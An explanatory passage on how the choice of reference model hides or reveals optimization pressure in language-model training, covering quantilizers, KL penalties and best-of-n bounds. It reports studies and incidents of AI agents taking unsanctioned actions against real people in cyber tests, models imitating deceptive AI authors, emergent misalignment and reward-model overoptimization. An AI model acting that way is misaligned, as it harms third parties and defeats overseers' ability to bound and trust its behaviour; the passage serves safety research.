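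Many developers also finish pretraining with a stage of higher-quality or more specialised data, known as midtraining. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Steerling-8B solved 14% of GSM8K problems at the end of its main pretraining, and 44% after another 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and maths data. Replacing the web text with model-written questions and answers gave almost the same score, 43%, so the maths data probably accounts for most of the gain. The checkpoints before and after this extra training could both reasonably be called the pretrained model. If we treat their scores of 14% and 44% as probabilities of sampling a correct answer, the KL divergence between them is at least 0.27 nats per question, as much as the whole fine-tuning stage in the server example.

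Midtraining data can also closely resemble supervised fine-tuning data. *MidTool* (2026) describes a mixture of 42% web pages, 23% PDFs, 26% code and 9% records of agents using tools. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their models would know the test format. A model trained on such data has already learned from demonstrations, even if its developers call it a base model.

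Other models now write much of the text that a model is pretrained on. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text and 800 billion of code. The training mixture in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) includes tasks for which a model generated both the problem and the solution from scratch. Developers commonly mix rewritten text with original web text because, as *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found, the combination consistently gave better results than rewritten text alone.

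Training on model-written text can pass the effects of selection from one model to another. Suppose a chat model, already trained to please human raters, rephrases a trillion tokens of web pages. A new model trained to predict those pages will produce some of the features those raters favored, although no rater has seen its outputs. KL divergence measured from the new model does not include that earlier selection.

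Liu and colleagues found signs of such selection in how finished base models behave. They gave several models 500 maths questions with no instructions or formatting, and a judge model decided whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate, so they called it "a nearly pure base model." On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when it received only the question and 23.8% when it first saw four worked examples, the traditional method. They suspect that its pretraining data joined questions directly to answers, and they describe the Qwen2.5 models as "SFT-like." *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the same instruction-following to heavy use of synthetic data. Both explanations are inferences by outsiders, but the models clearly behave differently, so ten nats from Qwen2.5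 doesn't represent the same amount of selection as ten nats from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Some researchers have brought reinforcement learning into pretraining. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have a model reason in writing before it predicts the next token, and give it a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. On the hardest tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. The experiment started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which already had basic reasoning abilities, rather than from scratch as the title might suggest. It used text from 4,428 competition maths problems and no KL penalty. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards a written thought by how much it raises the log probability of the actual next token.

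Neither reward measures human approval, so neither selects directly for a typical proxy score, but they affect rare outputs differently. If the reward is 1 for naming the correct token and 0 otherwise, the model does best by always naming the most likely token, even when that token is right only 60% of the time. This pushes the probability of every other token toward zero, so a dangerous continuation could almost vanish from tests of the reference and come back after later training. A reward based on log probability is highest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so it gives the model no such reason to suppress rare tokens.

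A developer can exclude the effects of midtraining's selection from the reference by using an earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint still reflects the filtering and the model-written text in the main pretraining stage.

### Dangerous authors in the training text

Pretraining text includes fraud, threats and plans for violence, as well as stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people. A model that predicts such text accurately must give dangerous continuations some probability. Selection for ability can raise that probability, even if harmfulness itself doesn't increase the score.

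Quantilizers need a trusted reference, and nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that a natural substitute is a model trained on human text, with a prompt saying that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task. With one sample, the result is about as safe as a random person who fits the description, and no more capable. With many samples and a scorer that favours ability, the highest-scoring sample could come from a better biologist than any now alive, an ordinary biologist on their best day, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. All three are unlikely under the reference, and stronger selection makes each more likely.

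Suppose one in a million texts sampled from the reference is the model's prediction of what a deceptive AI would write, and half of those score above the selection threshold. All other texts imitate humans, and fewer of them pass as the threshold rises. Once fewer than one in two million samples is a human imitation that passes, most of the selected texts are predictions of what a deceptive AI would write.

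| Human-style texts that pass | Selected texts that imitate the deceptive AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.8% |

The quantilizer's bound holds in every row. In the third row, 1/q is about 670,000, and texts that imitate the deceptive AI have become about 330,000 times as likely, so the bound gives little reassurance at that level of selection. The result depends on the assumption that a higher threshold excludes humans much faster than it excludes the AI.

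Hubinger and colleagues give a chess example of why this might be true. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, whereas in 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, the same will be true of more kinds of good work. A predictive model continuing an impressive document will then assign a high probability to an AI having written it, and some of the possible AI authors may be malign.

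They also argue that careful prompting can't remove the risk entirely. A developer might describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, for example because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. But a sufficiently capable malign AI could have faked whatever evidence the prompt describes, so the risk can't fall below the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing. If an honest answer to a request is less probable than that, the malign AI becomes the most likely source of the answer under the model's distribution. This doesn't require examples of superintelligent AI in the training data, only that the model assign some probability to such an AI.

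The danger also depends on how well the model can imitate such a system. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading even one such output is fatal, which is very cautious for a model of ordinary ability. They defend this by pointing out that nobody should trust advice from a human researcher who tries to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, even though the researcher has only human ability.

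Their evidence from a real model is much weaker than the argument. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it to an AI writer at the end. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's fine-tuning may have caused this, and they got different outputs when they tried again later. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Hubinger has since warned that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because pretraining text describes such systems much more negatively.

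Repeated sampling adds to the risk if each run has an independent probability p of imitating a deceptive AI. A user can then expect to encounter such an imitation after about 1/p runs. But Hubinger and colleagues note that runs may not be independent. The model might assign a high probability to one kind of author, AI or human, for this kind of document, even though the user is unsure which. Every run would then imitate the same kind of author, and drawing more samples would add little risk.

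Some of the remedies they consider would change the reference itself. A developer could train only on text from before capable AI existed, which lowers the floor but gives up a lot of useful data. Or they could remove all AI-written text so that the model might learn never to predict an AI author, but if even a little gets through, the model can no longer learn that rule. Current practice is the opposite, and a single training run can include trillions of model-written tokens. Most of those tokens are presumably harmless rephrasings, which needn't make malign authors more likely, but developers can no longer rely on the model having seen only human writing. The last remedy is to request only work that a human would plausibly have produced, which means staying in the upper rows of the table.

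Commenters on Jermyn's post disagreed about how much the statistical trade-off matters. One replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the training distribution is safe and the task requires little filtering, not to make generative models safer. This commenter expected the trade-off between safety and filtering to be fairly unimportant compared with the danger of an unsafe training distribution. The objection changes the emphasis of Jermyn's argument but doesn't support using the pretrained model as the reference, because the model's training text is the kind of distribution the commenter worried about.

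Another commenter wrote that the guarantee fails unless there is an upper limit on the gap between any action's proxy score and its true value. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, Taylor's bound only requires that the reference's average gap be finite and known. But if the gap has no upper limit, a few catastrophic texts can determine the average, and a test that misses them will make the reference look safe.

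A further reply suggested raising ability gradually. The developer would ask only for fairly good research, add the results to the training data and repeat, so that the same request produces better research over time. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump to an AI author, but he still worried that a gradual path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. Also, if the developer measured each round's pressure only relative to the latest model, the measurement would leave out the selection from earlier rounds.

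### Changing the text to change the reference

If dangerous continuations come from the training text, developers could try to remove that text or add better examples. Tice and colleagues tested both approaches by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same data. One version left out documents that mention AI. Two others added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations misbehave (one version) or behave well (the other). The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned. They wrote synthetic documents for some of the test questions and held back the rest.

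| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions for which the model had seen no documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, since they raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary web text may partly reflect a small model with little preference either way. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, and they acknowledge that choosing between two written options is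 much simpler than acting in the world.

Part of the improvement survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with aligned-AI documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The timing of the documents made only a small difference. The rate after fine-tuning was 15.2% when the researchers added them only in a final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic, and 13.2% when they included them throughout pretraining.

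In these results, the two demands on a reference conflict. The added documents make the reference safer, but a pressure measured from the finished base model doesn't include their effect. If the company's proxy score is a similar test of good behaviour, most of the improvement from 45% to 9% is hidden selection. Even the safer model isn't safe enough to give a useful bound. If it took a harmful action 6% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to 60%. The 6% is only an illustration, because test choices aren't free actions, but a forced choice between two options also can't show that the true rate is one in a million.

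Removing knowledge from pretraining data works better than removing bad conduct. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. The resulting models scored close to chance on one format of a related biology test and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. They also resisted relearning the knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

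A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Web search could therefore let an assistant take actions that the same model could hardly take without it, so testers should give a filtered reference the same tools as the final system.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering toxic text has been less successful in other studies. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. Toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may need some examples of bad conduct to learn to avoid it. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this. Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but adding examples of AIs that consider a harmful action and reject it worked much better.

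Harmful text in the pretraining data can also affect later training. In an artificial task, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) varied the share of pretraining data that showed an unwanted behaviour. All the models then learned the correct behaviour, followed by the unwanted one in a single narrow area. When pretraining contained more unwanted examples, the unwanted behaviour spread further into other areas, and the ratio of this spread to the change in the narrow area rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The task is far simpler than natural language, but the result suggests that a harmful tendency that is rare in the reference can still make later training more dangerous.

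### The prompt as part of the reference

A pretrained model has no fixed task, so it usually needs a prompt to act as an assistant. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1-Zero was trained with a system prompt that imposed a particular reasoning format. Its reinforcement learning therefore started from the distribution of the base model given that prompt.

The template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, can greatly change the reference. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks with different templates. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own and 0.0% with the one used to train R1-Zero. Training that starts with the R1 template first has to restore abilities that the template disrupted. The measured pressure will include that recovery, even if the final answers resemble those the model would have given without a template.

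Prompts that ask for ability do a kind of selection. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as conditioning, which means that the model predicts what would follow if the prompt had really appeared in its training text. Write c for the prompt and a for an output, and let r(a) be the output's probability averaged over all possible openings. Bayes' rule gives

r(a | c) / r(a) = P(c | a) / P(c)

The left side is the density ratio that the prompt produces. It can't exceed 1/P(c), so an unusual prompt can select much more strongly than a common one.

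Suppose 1% of the writers a model can imitate are experts and one in a million is a deceptive AI posing as an expert. The words "you are an extremely capable expert" fit half the texts by experts and half the texts by deceptive AIs, but only one in a thousand texts by ordinary writers.

| Author | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writer | 99% | 16.5% | 0.17 |
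| Expert | 1% | 83.5% | 83 |
| Deceptive AI posing as an expert | 0.0001% | 0.0083% | 83 |

The prompt moves the distribution over authors by 3.4 nats, about as much as best-of-80 would. But if the company uses the prompted model as its reference, it reports zero pressure before any search, and at most 1.4 nats after best-of-10. With the prompt, the probability of an output from the deceptive AI is 0.0083%, and best-of-10 can raise it at most tenfold, to 0.083%. A company that measured this probability without the prompt would announce a limit of 0.001%, which is 83 times too low.

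Jermyn noticed the same effect with a single sample. Adding "extremely capable" to the description of a good person gets top-level human performance, but also makes bad outcomes more likely. More selection can be hidden in a prompt if someone chose it from many candidates because it scored well, as in Wahi's case, where a rewritten prompt satisfied an automated judge.

A developer with access to the base model can count the prompt's contribution as they would an earlier training stage's, by comparing the base model's probability of each final output with and without the prompt. Much of that contribution may reflect formatting, because a base model without a prompt rarely writes in the style of an assistant. It would be more informative to start from a minimal prompt that sets only the task and format, then report the effect of words such as "expert" separately.

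Leaving out the prompt isn't a good solution either, because useful outputs may then be very rare. For example, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small models to work out whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones, using data in which correct step-by-step solutions were rare. After next-token prediction alone, the models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, but their accuracy rose quickly once reinforcement learning began. A pretrained model can therefore have a skill but use it too rarely for ordinary use.

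The best-of-n bound can be uninformative when useful outputs are rare under the pretrained model. If a useful output has probability u, a search needs about 3/u draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of a harmful output by at most n, so if harmful outputs have a probability of one in a million, the bound for that search is about 3/u in a million. When u is three in a million or less, the bound is at least 1 and places no limit on harmful outputs.

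| Probability of a useful output | Draws needed | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 95% |

In the last row, harmful outputs are as common as useful ones, so a search long enough to find a useful output will probably draw a harmful one too. The simpler limit np is about 3p/u, so the bound depends on how rare harmful outputs are relative to useful ones. The usual way to tighten it is to find a prompt that makes useful outputs more likely.

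But a prompt improves the bound only if it raises the probability of useful outputs by a larger factor than that of harmful ones. The expert prompt makes both 83 times as likely. It cuts the number of draws the search needs to find an expert from 299 to two, but lowers the bound on harm only from 0.03% to 0.017%.

For some tasks, today's base models no longer have this problem. Liu and colleagues found that with a suitable template, every base model they tested could produce correct maths answers within eight attempts. The Qwen2.5 models, which did best, are also the ones that seem to have been pretrained on questions and answers. A base model pretrained without such data would involve less hidden selection, but it would probably need more attempts or a stronger prompt to do as well.

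## The supervised fine-tuned model as reference

Developers of chat models typically start reinforcement learning from the SFT model, and researchers usually measure optimization pressure from it too. The SFT model usually answers a request where a pretrained model might only continue the text, so it needs far less search to produce something useful. But a lot of selection can go into the example responses it was trained on, and fine-tuning can make some harmful actions more common.

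### How it became the usual zero point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and then train the fine-tuned model to get high scores from the reward model. To keep the model from exploiting the reward model's errors, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference, which is often the SFT model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Training then maximizes

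average reward − β · KL(π || π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference and β sets the price of each nat.

Developers chose the SFT model as the reference for practical reasons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it encodes fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable, all of which a developer wants to keep. It can serve this purpose even if it has already undergone selection and its probability of harm is unknown. To compute the KL penalty, the training program compares each token's log probability under the current model and under a frozen copy of the reference. Every run with this penalty therefore produces a KL figure measured from the SFT model, without extra computation.

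The penalty limits density ratios only weakly. Beirami and colleagues note that the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(reward/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a coefficient of 0.0001, which makes the limit too large to matter in practice.

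### The scaling laws of 2022

The best-known measurements from this zero point come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Their initial policies were GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They optimized against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

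They shifted the scores so that the SFT model's average reward was zero, which made it the zero point for reward as well as for distance. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and how much data it learned from. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the result of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 well.

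These constants also depend on the reference, so anyone who changes it has to fit the curve again. Suppose fine-tuning moved the model 10 nats from the pretrained model, and the next stage adds one nat whichever reference is used. Then d rises from 0 to 1 when measured from the SFT model, but only from 3.16 to 3.32 when measured from the pretrained model. The same constants would therefore predict very different gains for the same training.

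Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its KL grows roughly with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, and its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting either the proxy score or the gold reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy score.

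The KL penalty had little effect in these experiments beyond stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero everywhere else in the paper. Their curves plot average reward, so they can't show whether rare harmful responses became more common.

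Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which of Gao's two forms is better.

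Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimize against a proxy trained on M comparisons. In their model, the gain in gold reward grows at most as the square root of the KL budget or of log M, whichever is smaller. Optimizing beyond roughly log M nats therefore can't add anything that the data support, and collecting 500 times as many comparisons justifies only about 6 more nats. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed the square root of log M closely, though log M itself fitted almost as well in most tests.

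The proof assumes a "reward-blind" reference, whose choices are independent of the gold rewards. A model fine-tuned on answers that someone picked for their quality doesn't meet this condition. In the experiments, the reference was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Aouad and colleagues say that Gao's distances are measured from the "pre-trained policy", but Gao measured them from fine-tuned models. Read literally, that description implies that the distances include the change made by fine-tuning.

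### Less search for a useful answer

After fine-tuning, a model can fairly often complete a task that it never completed before. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B solved none of a set of test tasks, even with eight attempts at each. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 10% of them on an average attempt and 32% within eight attempts.

A shorter search gives harmful outputs fewer chances to appear. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a useful output from one in 1,000 to one in two. Reaching a 95% chance of finding a useful output then takes five draws instead of 2,995. If the probability of a harmful output stays at one in a million, the best-of-n limit on the probability of harm falls from 0.3% to 0.0005%.

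Harmful answers also usually become rarer on the prompts testers try, because the example responses often include refusals. In the model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on ordinary web text, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 34% after fine-tuning, although part of that drop may come from the prompt, which asked for good behaviour only in the test after fine-tuning. Harmful answers can still be too common, as Angell and colleagues found when they sampled safety-trained models repeatedly.

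### Selection hidden in the examples

The fine-tuning examples can already be heavily optimized. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2 used best-of-n outputs for further fine-tuning. Suppose a company draws 64 answers to each prompt, keeps the one that its reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes a model that copies these winners perfectly. The company then runs best-of-8 on the new model with the same reward model. Each of the eight candidates is already the best of 64, so the final answer is distributed like the best of 512 draws from the original model.

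The company can report 1.20 nats, the formula's value for best-of-8. The formula gives 5.24 nats when the reference is the model that wrote the original answers. The 1.20 figure leaves out the 64 draws because they happened before fine-tuning.

As in pretraining, selection can also come from another company's model. NVIDIA started its reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of R1, its reward-trained reasoning model. If NVIDIA measured pressure from this starting point, the figure would leave out whatever R1's training had selected for. Measuring from the original Qwen model would include the effect of that fine-tuning, but couldn't separate the effect of R1's rewards from an ordinary change of style.

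### A rare action that becomes 8,000 times as likely

Suppose a pretrained model takes some harmful action with probability one in a million, and fine-tuning raises this to one in 1,000. If a company then applies best-of-8 with a scorer that ranks the harmful action above everything else, the probability becomes 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%.

| Stage | Probability of the action | Ratio to the SFT model | Ratio to the pretrained model |
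|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 1 |
| SFT model | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| After best-of-8 | 0.8% | 8 | 8,000 |

The stated pressure of 1.20 nats sounds mild. The action is only eight times as likely as under the stated reference, but about 8,000 times as likely as under the pretrained model. If the company multiplied the pretrained model's probability of harm by eight, its announced limit would be a thousand times too low.

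Naming the pretrained model as the reference may not expose the problem. If fine-tuning raised the probability of this one action and scaled down all the others in proportion, the KL divergence from the pretrained model to the final system would be 1.26 nats. That is only 0.06 nats more than the divergence from the SFT model, so the company would have to report the density ratio for the harmful action or test the SFT model directly. A test of the SFT model with 1,000 samples would miss the action 37% of the time.

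In this example, fine-tuning also weakens the guarantee it was supposed to improve. If it makes useful outputs 500 times as likely, from one in 1,000 to one in two, five draws are enough to find one. But the limit on harm for those five draws is 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for the pretrained model's 2,995 draws, because fine-tuning raises the harmful action's probability by a larger factor than that of useful outputs.

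Fine-tuning can encourage behaviour that the examples don't contain, so a thousandfold increase could occur even if the developer never included the harmful action among them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code.

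These examples were deliberately bad, and GPT-4o was a finished chat model rather than a pretrained one, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. But the result does show that testers can't infer an SFT model's probability of harm by reading its training examples, or by testing only the kinds of task those examples cover. If the artificial-task study described earlier is a guide, the same fine-tuning data could be riskier for one pretrained model than for another.

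### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers replace the reference during training. NVIDIA found that in long runs the KL penalty can come to dominate training, so that the model hardly changes. It therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimizer, particularly when test scores had stalled or dropped. Each reset brings the KL divergence from the reference down to zero without changing the model.

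If each round reaches its best policy, we can calculate how much pressure the resets hide. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The second round does the same to the result. After m rounds, the total factor before rescaling is exp(m · reward/β), the same as for a single round from the original reference with a penalty of β/m. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) both state this equivalence.

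Suppose a harmful action has a probability of one in a million, the reward model assigns it a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and β is 0.2. Each round then multiplies the odds of the action by about 148.

| Round | Probability of the action | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
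| 3 | 77% | 2.40 nats | 10.0 nats |

After the third round, a developer who measures KL only from the current reference gets 2.4 nats. Even adding up the three rounds gives only 2.5 nats, a quarter of the true total. In a rough analysis of repeated training, Gao and colleagues assumed that d, rather than KL, adds up across rounds. On that assumption, four rounds of one nat each leave the model 16 nats from where it started.

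In the same 2026 work on gradient regularization, resets gave better results than a penalty that was weaker from the start. They also did better than a penalty that weakened on schedule while the reference stayed fixed, even though resets and the scheduled penalty have the same best policy in every round. Resets probably help because each new reference keeps the model near outputs on which the reward model has so far been reliable.

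In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. A basic reinforcement learning method first drives this probability close to zero, even while the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially long to recover. A penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the model to get near the best policy. If the reference is reset to the current model each round, the penalty can be strong in every round and the model can still move far from where it started.

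So developers have good reason to reset the reference for training, but they can still keep the original SFT model for reporting and compute the final outputs' probabilities under it. Readers also need to know which model a paper means by "the reference". In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for knowledge, the reference can be the base model or an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from the policy that produced the current batch of samples, so the penalty doesn't measure the total distance.

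### Training without a KL penalty

Other developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. Training started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, used a rule that checks the final answer to assign rewards, and raised accuracy on a competition maths test from near 0% to 50%.

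DAPO limits each update, but the limit is reset at each round of sampling. Once a token's probability has risen by 28% since the latest round, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. The next round starts from the new probability, so a token that rose by the full 28% every time would become a thousand times as likely after 28 rounds. Limiting each update therefore doesn't bound the total density ratio, just as a small KL from the latest reference doesn't bound the total KL.

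NVIDIA argues against always dropping the penalty, because the case for removal often applies to models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning, while its own starting model could already reason coherently. A small penalty kept training stable and outputs diverse. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty made a common method fail when rewards were sparse, though that penalty was the one tied to recent samples. But *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* found that removing the penalty had no noticeable effect on training.

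Training reports from 2026 describe different practices. *Agents-K1* (2026) keeps a KL penalty toward the frozen starting model. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) adds one only for unlikely tokens in unsuccessful attempts, to stop the outputs from becoming too uniform. Readers can't tell how far the final model is from the SFT model just from whether training used a KL penalty.

### A reward-trained agent as reference

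A company might instead use an agent already trained with reinforcement learning as the reference for a new search. The stated pressure then omits all the optimization from that training, and the agent's own probability of harm may be too high to support any useful guarantee.

Recent tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrate this. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and cautions that it can't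 yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selected among actions from a reference with this rate, its guarantee would allow unsanctioned action in up to 82% of runs. The true rate could also be higher. If the runs were independent, its 95% upper limit would be about 13.5%, and ten times that is more than 100%. AISI also reports that some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs weren't fully independent.

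The pooled figure combines very different models. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total, a rate of 21%. The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35, a rate of 3%. With Mythos 5 as the reference under these conditions, even a quantilizer that kept the best fifth of actions would have no guarantee. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a tenfold limit would cap the rate at 29%, although a single event isn't enough to establish the 3% base rate.

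Using an earlier reference wouldn't make such an agent any safer. Suppose the agent takes unsanctioned action in 21% of runs, while its SFT model did so in only 1 of 100,000 runs under the same conditions. Reward training would then have made such action about 21,000 times as likely, and a further tenfold selection would still give a limit above 100% on the rate of unsanctioned action.

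## Human demonstrations as reference

A company can also use the actions of trusted people, rather than a model's outputs, as the reference. In the ideal case, every candidate action comes from a real person. For example, the company asks its administrators to deal with a full disk, records what they do, and uses a quantilizer to choose among the best-scoring actions. No reward model has shaped these actions, and in an established job, accident records give some idea of how often people cause harm. A model trained to copy the administrators would add its own errors, which are a separate problem.

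### Why people's actions are a natural baseline

Taylor's proposal relies on people rarely taking bizarre shortcuts, even when a shortcut would satisfy the literal goal. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to cure cancer and lowers cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. A system that maximizes its score might choose this plan, but a quantilizer that samples from human actions probably wouldn't, because hardly anyone would do this.

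The same reasoning applies to delegation. An agent that only needs a good enough result might still build a maximizer to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer is bizarre under its reference distribution. That was a safe assumption in 2015, but many people now hand tasks to AI agents, so delegation would be much more likely under a reference distribution built from recordings made today. Like pretraining text, recent recordings may also include work drafted by a language model, which would bring in that model's hidden selection.

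*Another view of quantilizers* explains why it can be enough to trust a score only on average over the reference. Among the paperclip factories that people run, those with higher output tend to be more useful to their owners, but a factory with extremely high output is probably bad for them. If an action is very unlikely under the reference, the score can enormously overestimate its value and still be accurate on average. An agent that prepares for the worst errors compatible with that average should use a quantilizer, or do nothing if even the best quantilizer can't guarantee a positive result.

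A human reference also needs some variety. One person in one exact situation will usually do the same thing each time, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose from. The company can get variety by asking many people, or the same person on different days or with the options in a different order. The people and conditions it chooses are part of the reference, since administrators working at three in the morning will make different mistakes from those working at noon.

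### The user's own policy

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a variant that uses the policy of the AI's user as the reference. The AI must not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user worked alone. This standard doesn't require the user's probability of harm to be small in absolute terms, because the user would have taken the same risks without the AI.

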